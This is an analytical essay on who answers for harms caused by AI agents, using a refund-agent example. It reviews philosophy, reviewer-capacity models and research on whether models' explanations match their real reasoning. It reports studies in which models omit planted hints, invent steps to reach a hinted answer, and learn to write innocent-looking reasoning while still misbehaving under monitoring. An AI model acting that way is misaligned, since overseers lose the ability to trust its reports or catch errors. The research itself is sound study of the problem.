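Maximilian Kiener accepts that people can be faultless but argues that they are still responsible. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he understands responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can reasonably ask a person to justify what she did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require fault.

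Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. The parents would rightly be appalled if he told them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains their reaction with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had a reason to protect pedestrians, and since he failed, the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. His answer may simply be that he did his best and could not have prevented the death.

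Kiener then applies this to AI systems, which many people help to build and run. In one of his cases, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and the owner, Dan, fits tyres with less grip on wet roads. In fog, the software mistakes a brief clearing for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because responsibility does not divide "like a pie" into smaller shares as more people contribute. Engineers, testers, regulators and users are all answerable if they all contributed, so on this view AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias described.

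The abundance of responsibility depends on Kiener's assumption that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a duty to guard against the harms it normally risks causing. This is plausible for the retailer and the designer, who both knew the agent would be deciding refunds, but less so for the developer, who sells a general-purpose model and has never seen the returns policy. Under a narrower duty, fewer people would be answerable, but some still would be.

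Kiener admits that abundance creates a dilemma. Nobody has the time to question everyone who contributed, but picking out one or two seems arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that someone voluntarily take responsibility, which lets others direct their questions to that person. The dilemma is mild for the retailer's customers because they bought their goods from the retailer, not the developer, and so have a good reason to go to the retailer first.

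Whether this closes the gap depends on what the customer wants. Kiener says that answering for a harm doesn't require a detailed explanation of how it happened, so the retailer can answer for the refusal by describing its precautions, apologising, paying the $180 and promising to add a date calculator. The agent could do none of this on its own behalf. But the customer may never learn why the model miscounted, in which case the retailer's answer is weaker than the explanation that the first of the three tests requires from the agent.

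Critics may object that answering for a harm without being at fault isn't real responsibility, or that it still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that these critics must explain why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answer for harms. This reply is persuasive when the dispute is over a refund, but less so when someone has died, because the wish for punishment that Danaher describes may remain even after a sincere and complete answer.

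Da Silva raises a related doubt about whether responsibility gaps can be filled just by assigning responsibility to someone. Making someone legally liable can still leave no one morally responsible, and an apology from a chief executive who joined after the harm may mean little. The doubt is weaker in the retailer's case, because the retailer chose the agent and profits from it.

### What a reviewer can check

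The retailer could try to meet the control condition by having a person approve every decision. In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (January 2026), Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar argue that this stops working as the number of decisions grows. They examine companies where AI agents write software, automated tests check it and an employee approves it. The employee has authority over a change if the organisation recognises her as the person who decides on it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the change does, why, and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has gone ahead and nobody had both authority and capacity.

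Romanchuk and Bondar's model compares how fast agents produce decisions with how fast a person can properly check them. Companies can produce more decisions by running more agents, but a person's working hours are fixed. Past some point, which varies by workplace, the reviewer stops examining the work and approves it because the automated tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. An approval looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer understood what she was approving.

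They include no data, but the refund case illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the retailer assigns one full-time employee to review the agent's decisions. She works 160 hours a month and a proper check takes three minutes, so she can check 3,200 claims a month. The table compares the present 5,000 claims with a tenfold increase, assuming that she picks claims at random and spots every error in those she checks.

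| Claims a month | Hours needed to check all | Share she can check | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals she finds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 64% | 10 | 6.4 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 6.4% | 100 | 6.4 |

She works equally hard and finds the same number of errors in both cases, but the number she misses rises from about 4 to about 94. If the retailer requires her to approve every claim, she has just under two minutes for each at the lower volume and about 12 seconds at the higher. In 12 seconds she could read the agent's summary but not look up the delivery date.

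This limits what she can fairly answer for. She is responsible for the 3,200 claims she checks, for choosing them sensibly, and for telling her managers how many she can't check. If she signs the other 46,800 as though she had checked them, she is responsible for that false impression, although a manager who demanded the signatures shares the fault. She is not responsible for the errors in those claims, because she had no means of finding them. Blaming her for those errors would make her a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for someone close to a system who takes the blame for its failures despite having little control over it.

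The manager who raised the volume to 50,000 had both authority and capacity for that decision, even though nobody had both for most of the refusals that followed. He made one decision, had as long as he needed, and could have worked out the 6.4% in a minute. He may have had good reasons, such as a low error rate and an easy appeal, but he has to give them, and he can't point to the reviewer's signature as evidence that someone checked the claims.

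Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. A company can limit the volume of decisions to what its staff can check, which would mean hiring 16 reviewers to handle 50,000 claims. It can make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system's overall results. Or it can openly let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation, which they think gives up individual responsibility. The second option suits the retailer best because it makes the person who sets the volume answer for the errors it causes.

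Their argument that more automated tests make the problem worse is less convincing. They say that reviewers with limited time turn to the easiest signal, so each added test draws attention away from the work itself. That may well happen, but a date calculator would still prevent the miscounts, so fewer customers would lose money even though the reviewer would understand the claims no better.

They also restrict their argument to decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would be serious. They count payments among these, so approved refunds probably fall within the argument, but the retailer can reverse a refusal if the customer complains. Some customers won't complain, and the reviewer could protect them by checking only refusals. If the agent refuses one claim in ten, checking every refusal takes 25 hours a month at the present volume. At 50,000 claims a month it would take 250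 hours, and she would again have time for only 64% of the checks.

### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga claim to have found a limit that no amount of reviewing can remove, unlike a shortage of time, which more reviewers would solve. In *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), they model "human-agent collectives", groups of people and AI agents that influence one another's actions. They ask whether responsibility for an outcome can always be divided among the individual members, and set four conditions for doing so legitimately.

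- Attributability: a member can have a share only if its own action made a difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one member must have a share above some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents react to one another, as when an agent proposes a trade, a trader adjusts it and the agent responds. The model scores each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend on the whole loop, and that no person or agent in it can foresee those outcomes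 with a probability above 1 − *A*.

By the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share is at most 1 − *A*, so the shares in a loop of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). Attributability rules out giving any share to outsiders, who made no difference. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three, this limit on *A* is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits can't help unless they also make the agents less autonomous. These three conditions produce the contradiction without Non-Vacuity.

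Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial collectives by computer, and in all of them the limit appeared where the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this confirms their calculations are consistent but does not show that real organisations fit the model.

A critic would most naturally drop Completeness. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that relaxing it, for example by requiring the shares to reach only 80%, would raise the limit without removing it. This answers critics who think responsibility is a fixed total, some of which may go unassigned, but not Kiener, who denies that there is a total. If Carol and Dan can each be fully responsible for the same crash, there is nothing for their shares to add up to. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole made a difference.

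The Foreseeability Bound is also doubtful. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills him. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the bound limits his share of the responsibility to 17%, and nobody else can take the other 83%. The conditions conflict even though the case involves no AI or loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below their limit by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is not true of the gunman.

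The bound on the retailer's responsibility depends on how the outcome is described. The chance of a wrong refusal on any one claim is 0.2%, so the retailer's share of responsibility for it could be at most 0.2%. The chance of at least one wrong refusal during the month is over 99.9%, so the retailer's share for that could be nearly 100%. The same distinction between single decisions and overall policy separates the reviewer from the manager who set the volume.

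The theorem wouldn't apply to the refund agent in any case. If the reviewer's corrections reach the agent only later, such as in a monthly update, there is no loop of the kind the theorem requires. If they reached it at once, the loop would have two members and a limit of 0.5. An agent whose decisions differ from what the staff would approve in about one claim in 500 scores far below that limit, whether it handles 5,000 claims or 50,000. The result is more relevant to groups of highly autonomous agents that continually react to people, such as the trading systems in Tibebu and Shemtaga's example.

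### Whether a different arrangement would help

Nguyen and colleagues claim that some arrangements leave nobody accountable. They base this on earlier papers and interviews, not on a theorem. They began with 472 search results on AI and unaccountability and ended with 15 papers that discussed the problem in substance. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from a larger project of their own. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on the social side of AI, for example as responsible AI researchers.

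Nguyen and colleagues derived 20 conditions from this material, grouped them into nine categories of problem, and turned each condition into a question to which "no" is a warning sign. For instance, they ask whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for harmful outcomes, whether that person has the authority to intervene, and whether human oversight can keep up with the system. They also found eight links between the categories. For example, when many companies supply parts of a system, the system becomes harder to understand and each company can more easily blame another.

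Two of the conditions came only from the interviews. One is that people who build or run AI systems often don't know which accountability standards apply to them. The other is the claim that nobody can punish an AI, which interviewees made without the legal or philosophical reasons that scholars give.

Any current AI agent would get a "no" on at least three of the 20 questions: whether it is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. So the refund agent would start with three warnings even if the retailer managed it perfectly. Those three are among the 17 warnings the researchers found in OpenClaw.

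Changing the arrangement would answer most of the claim, and Nguyen and colleagues largely accept this. They place the conditions on a scale by how much would have to change. At one end, existing measures are enough. The retailer could name one person who answers for the refund programme, give her the power to suspend the agent, and cap the volume. Problems in the middle need new rules or incentives, such as a liability law that makes carelessness cost more than it saves.

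No arrangement can remove the conditions at the far end, because every candidate lacks a capacity that accountability requires. Their main example is an AI that can't experience punishment. They argue that governance can then only contain the problem by restricting the system's use, or move it by making people liable regardless of fault. But the AI's incapacity leaves nobody accountable only if the AI is the sole candidate. The retailer is also a candidate, and it can explain its policy, pay and change its practice. If Kiener is right that people can be answerable without fault, a retailer that accepts this role does more than pay for somebody else's wrong.

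The remaining obstacle is that the people in charge may not want to change the arrangement. Nguyen and colleagues warn that solving the technical problems would not be enough, because some organisations benefit from unclear accountability and resist reform. Matthias, who in 2004 traced the responsibility gap to the nature of learning machines, told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling powerful companies like Google and Apple. The retailer has a similar incentive on a smaller scale. With one reviewer and 50,000 claims a month, it avoids 2,340 hours of checking. A named owner of the refund programme would have to justify that saving to the customers whose valid claims the agent refused.

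## Experiments on whether a model's explanation matches its actual process

If the retailer puts one person in charge of answering for refunds, she can ask the agent why it refused to refund the coffee machine and get a clear reply within seconds. But she can only pass that reply on in good conscience if it describes what actually led to the refusal. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether language models' explanations do this, mostly using exam questions rather than customer claims.

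An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing or close to how a person would reason, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because the designer's instructions told it to count from the order date, but it tells the customer that her machine shows signs of misuse. That reply is plausible, because retailers do refuse refunds for misuse, but it is unfaithful. If the agent said it had counted 37 days from the order date, the reply would be faithful, even though the reason is a bad one under the retailer's policy. The refunds manager would still prefer the faithful reply, because she could use it to see what to fix.

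In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out stricter conditions for chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The answer must depend on the steps in the text and not on some unstated factor. The text must also state every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

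### The hint test

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they plant a reason and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option, because there the hint probably made the difference.
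4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whichever answer the models had picked.

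Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with six kinds of hint and two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These figures are still widely quoted, but they describe only two models.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic exam and 198 graduate-level science problems. It answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only reordered the options and rarely changed the answer. The other five added text pointing to a wrong answer, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

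Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning text in those cases openly relied on the hint. It judged that the text did in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor predictor of the rate, since two models with 32 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

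DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies. A buyer therefore can't treat either number as a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. The table gives the results for the five text hints under two scoring methods: Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, and a search for telltale words followed by a vote among three other models on any text without them.

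| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
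| The automatic grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had found this option through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules fairly often, but disclosed social pressure much less often. Refund agents face social pressure routinely. A customer who writes that the agent approved an identical claim last month gives it something close to the hint in the first row. If the remark persuaded the agent to approve her claim, the agent might well omit it from its stated reasons.

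### How scoring changes the result

The last two columns of the table differ by as much as 43 percentage points for the same texts. The gap is widest for the professor hint, where the word search counts any text that reports the professor's belief as an acknowledgement. A model might write that the professor favours C and then set out to solve the problem independently. The word search would count this, but a judge looking for reliance on the professor might not.

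Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three ways of scoring all 10,276 cases. Word search alone finds acknowledgement in 74.4% of them, word search with the vote in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. The scoring method can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under word search with the vote, at 98.9%, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does the scoring, at 68.3%.

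No one labelled the texts by hand, so the study does not establish which method is right. Figures from different studies are even harder to compare, because the hints and the models usually differ too. It seems that models often leave out something that changed their answer, and that some do so far more than others. A retailer choosing between two models on this basis would have to test both on its own claims, score them the same way, and check a sample by eye.

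### What the customer gets to read

All of these scores concern the reasoning text, which the customer normally never sees. When Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for telltale words, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. These counts are rough, and a mention doesn't prove the model treated the hint as a reason, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

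*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives a similar breakdown of 10,506 cases from 12 models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning text in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In the remaining cases, about 32%, it acknowledged the hint in both.

Young may overstate the gap in describing it as models suppressing what they had recognised. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer but did not ask them to justify it, so a model that gave only a letter would count as having left the hint out. A fairer test of concealment would ask the models for their reasons and then check whether they left out the hint.

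Whatever the motive, the refunds team can learn more from the agent's reasoning text than from the message it sends the customer, who has the most reason to ask for an explanation but gets the less informative one. The designer should therefore save the reasoning text wherever the developer makes it available.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, and it leads a model to reconsider option C. The model finds a real argument for C, writes it down, and chooses C because of it. The text omits the hint but correctly reports the argument that led to the answer.

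The test can also count cases in which the model didn't use the hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can change their answers when someone merely removes a comma. If adding any sentence would have changed a model's answer, the new answer would sometimes match the hint by chance, and the model would have had no use of the hint to report.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may exaggerate unfaithfulness but reply that any notable degree of it is dangerous. That doesn't help a retailer judge how large the problem is. Their requirement that an explanation disclose every critical cause is a better answer, at least where someone has to account for a decision. If a customer's remark prompted the agent to look for a reason to approve her claim, the manager needs to know about the remark, even if the agent found a good reason. Otherwise the manager can't stop the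 next customer from using the same trick.

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without checking it by other means, though they don't want people to ignore it. They think researchers often rely on it unchecked. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it classified 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the text as a true account of what the model had computed. These figures are approximate. In a sample of 100 papers, human readers came within one step of GPT-4o's rating on a five-step scale 80% of the time.

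They also acknowledge that the text can be useful for monitoring. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard task, and a plan to cheat can then show up in the text. But the agent could probably settle most refund claims without writing anything, so its written reasons are weaker evidence of how it decided.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the cause of an answer in the model's internal activity instead of planting one in the question. Lindsey and colleagues (2025, summarised by Barez and colleagues) traced which internal features contributed to the answer when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features worked like a lookup table, combining something near 36 with something near 60, while others did addition. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one, and didn't mention the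 lookup.

In another of their examples, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4 and included an invented value of 0.8. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it led to 4. This explanation is worse than the one about carrying digits, because a reader who trusted it would believe that the model had solved the problem.

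These examples matter for the refund agent because its miscounts are arithmetic errors. If it wrongly finds that 31 days have passed and the manager asks how it got that number, it may say it subtracted the delivery date from the claim date, as a careful clerk would. The manager would find nothing wrong with that method, but the agent may have used a different one.

Barez and colleagues think a model's explanation can differ from its actual process partly because a language model processes information in many components at once, while its explanation has to be a single sequence of sentences. Much of their evidence comes from smaller models, so it is uncertain how much this affects the largest ones.

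Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which sentences in a chain of thought affect the answer. They stopped a model at each step of a mathematics problem, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, the model wondered at two steps whether it had made a mistake, in almost the same way. One step had no effect, but the other exposed a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

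Other models that read only the text were better than a simple baseline at identifying which steps had mattered, but far worse than the reruns showed was possible. Steps that mattered were also rarer in answers to easier problems. If that holds outside mathematics, a manager who reads the agent's reasoning on a routine claim will often read steps that did not affect the agent's decision.

### Predicting what the model will do next

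An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If the agent says it refused a claim because 30 days had passed since the order, the manager should be able to predict that it will refuse other claims for the same reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether explanations help people make such predictions. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Observers predict its answer for another patient who differs in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

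Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help observers predict its behavior. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five other language models as observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between accuracy without explanations and perfect prediction. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, would close a third of the gap.

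This is the best evidence that models' explanations carry information. It also avoids a weakness of the hint test, which has less to measure as newer models become less likely to follow hints. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, and around 7% for the leading models, were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

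If the refund agent refused 500 claims a month and 7% of its explanations were this misleading, 35 customers a month would be misled about how it decides, more than three times the number it wrongly refuses. No one has measured the rate for refunds, and the rate varied a lot between subjects. Explanations closed 43% of the gap on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model knows anything about itself that other models don't. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in all five families. Gemma 3 showed the advantage even though it writes no separate reasoning text to consult, which suggests some introspection. Herrewijnen and colleagues had argued that models have no access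 to the process behind their outputs, and this result is evidence against the absolute form of that claim. But the advantage is small. Explanations from other models, which had no access to the original model's process, supplied 88% to 95% of the benefit.

Explanations may help people less than they helped the observers in that study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from seeing each question a second time. Language models acting as observers in Hong and Roth's study gained roughly 15 to 30 percentage points.

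The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred from it that GPT-4 would also call police work dangerous. The study is small and GPT-4 is old, but the pattern is bad for accountability because a complaints panel that reads the agent's explanations could become much surer of its judgement without judging much better.

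The manager would do better to ask for something she can check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to change a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, then gave each model its edited text to see whether the verdict changed. Larger models succeeded more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits looked more like what a human would choose but reversed the verdict less often. In the refund case, the manager could ask the agent what delivery date would have earned the customer a refund, enter that date, and see whether the agent approves the claim.

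### Reports from agents at work

Most of these experiments examine a single answer, but an agent may work through dozens of steps and report on its progress. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested such reports by giving four leading 2025 models an impossible task. Software rejected every piece of data they submitted, each time for a new reason. With every action, the models had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

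The models also had a tool that was described as resetting their internal state but did nothing. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Changing only the description was enough to produce the drop, and in two of the four models the drop persisted even when they were explicitly told to ignore such language.

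Szeider leaves open whether the models misreported a stable state or accurately reported a state that the wording had changed. Either would mislead an operator. If an agent reports that a stubborn problem is under control, the operator should check whether the task has progressed, because the optimism may come from a tool's name.

### Training models to report their reasons

Developers could try to fix this problem through training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, using two small models of 8 billion parameters. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. In one example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report could make a helpful act look like an attempt to take credit. They then rewarded the model if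 its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't.

The score is a correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. For inserted words, it rose from near zero to 0.536 in Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 in Qwen3-8B. If the errors are evenly balanced, 0.536 means that explanations were right about the insertion in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported scores for biased hints were higher, at 0.664 and 0.607. But the paper prints the same two numbers for a different training method, so one pair may be a copying mistake.

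That other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became good at this, but still failed to mention the influence when explaining their decisions. Detecting a cause and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, so a developer who tested only for detection could miss the failure to disclose.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but mostly not to new kinds of influence. Llama3.1-8B, trained only on inserted words, scored just 0.178 on biased hints, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered, but they didn't update those records as the models changed, so part of the gain may not reflect better disclosure. A retailer could not assume that training against one kind of influence would protect against others that customers might try.

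Rewarding explanations can also backfire. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised models for suspicious reasoning text, and the models learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing to misbehave. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding explanations that match the model's behaviour, rather than text that looks good. A company that trained its agent on how satisfied customers were with its explanations would be rewarding plausibility.

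### People misreport their reasons too

A defender of AI agents could say that people don't meet this standard. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. Shoppers, for instance, may list a product's merits when something in their surroundings swayed them. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option someone has just chosen for another, and many people fail to notice and give reasons for a choice they never made. The clerk who refused a refund may sincerely say that she misread a date, when a rude message had made her careless.

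Barez and colleagues give three reasons for still asking more of models than of people. First, people in critical jobs are cross-examined and checked against documents and licences, while users often trust a model's chain of thought without checking it. Second, training can separate what a model thinks from what it says, even by accident, and people don't normally undergo such training. Third, it is acceptable for researchers to inspect a model's internal activity, but it would be wrong to inspect a person's thoughts at will.

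The argument about training is the weakest, since people who work in offices also learn which reasons sound acceptable. The argument about inspection is right in principle but doesn't help a retailer much. Barez and colleagues admit that the most precise methods scale poorly, and a company that rents a model from its developer usually can't look inside it anyway.

The point about cross-examination is the strongest because it shows that human accountability never depended on self-knowledge alone. The manager doesn't have to believe the clerk, because she can look up the delivery date, compare the refusal with the clerk's other decisions that week, ask why a similar claim succeeded, and see whether the same mistake happens next month. The manager knows that this evidence can contradict the clerk's account.

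Questioning a model is less revealing than questioning the clerk. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models tend to agree with the people they talk to. If the manager suggests that the agent used the wrong date, it may apologise and agree even when it used the right one. But she can have the agent handle the same claim again with no memory of the first time, which she can't do with the clerk.

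### What logs and reruns can supply

For the coffee machine, a useful log would contain the customer's message, the agent's instructions at the time, the dates it retrieved from the database, the model version, and the decision. Ordinary software should write the log, because a summary by the model would have the same weaknesses as its other explanations. If the log shows that the agent was instructed to count from the order date, the manager has found the fault without asking the agent. If the instructions and dates in the log are correct, she knows the model miscounted, but not why.

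She can learn more by resubmitting the same claim, say 50 times. If the agent refuses it in 40 of those runs, something in the claim is misleading the model, and she can look for it by changing one detail at a time, such as the date format or a remark in the customer's message. If the agent approves all 50, the original refusal was probably a random error. With an error rate of one in 500, 50 reruns would have only about a 10% chance of producing another refusal. If the designer has turned off the model's random choice of words, she would have to vary the claim's wording slightly, since identical inputs would mostly produce identical answers.

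She can also apply the hint test to the retailer's own claims to find influences that the agent never mentions. She could run 1,000 past claims through the agent, each with and without a sentence saying that it approved an identical claim last month. If the sentence raises approvals from 90% to 96%, it influences decisions, whatever explanations the agent gives.

These tests have limits even when the retailer runs them well. They require the same model that made the decision, but developers update and withdraw models, which may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 received two very different scores. The tests find only the influences that somebody thinks to test. They also describe an agent's usual behavior better than they explain a single decision. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

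Herrewijnen and colleagues think a model's explanations can help with audits and with contesting decisions, but are not enough on their own when an autonomous system makes high-stakes decisions. Even combined with logs and reruns, explanations would give a complaints panel less than a good human witness does. If the error was a random lapse, the most the panel could learn is that the model errs about once in 500 claims and that this was one of those times. Reruns can show that a remark changes the agent's decisions, but someone still has to judge whether it should. If Fenoglio is right, a model's reply would not count as a justification.

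The panel would also depend on the companies for its evidence. The customer can't rerun her claim or read the log, so she has to rely on the retailer to keep the records, test the agent and report the results to her honestly. The retailer may have to rely on the developer to keep the old model available.

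## Experiments, interviews and surveys on who gets blamed and who has to explain

Good logs help the customer with the broken coffee machine only if somebody at the retailer reads them and answers her. The four-step argument assumes that somebody will, on the grounds that responsibility returns to people when software can't hold it. Researchers have studied whether people behave that way by paying volunteers to cheat through machines, asking managers who is accountable for a faulty document, and interviewing employees who have to explain software's decisions.

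### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that many people are less honest when a machine acts for them than when they act in person. Presumably, these people don't feel fully responsible for what the machine does. The researchers used a game that behavioural scientists have long used to measure cheating, in which the participant watches a die roll on a screen, reports the number, and earns one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and a player who reported ten sixes earned 60.

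In the first study, 597 people in the United States were randomly assigned to play the game in one of four ways. One group reported its own rolls. The other three had a simple computer program report for them, and differed in how they told it what to do.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
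| A program learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three program groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

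Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. To cheat through rules, a participant has to write down that a 1 should be reported as a 6. With the dial, she can ask for profit and let the program misreport the rolls. The retailer's managers have a similar choice. Few would write an instruction to refuse valid claims, but "keep refund costs low" is easy to write, and the agent might treat some customers the same way under either instruction.

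The 15% figure depends on a strict definition of honesty. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch away was classed as a partial cheat. The main findings held when they analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. The explanation is less certain than the behaviour, because the researchers asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern. The stakes were also only a few cents from a research budget, far less than a customer's $180.

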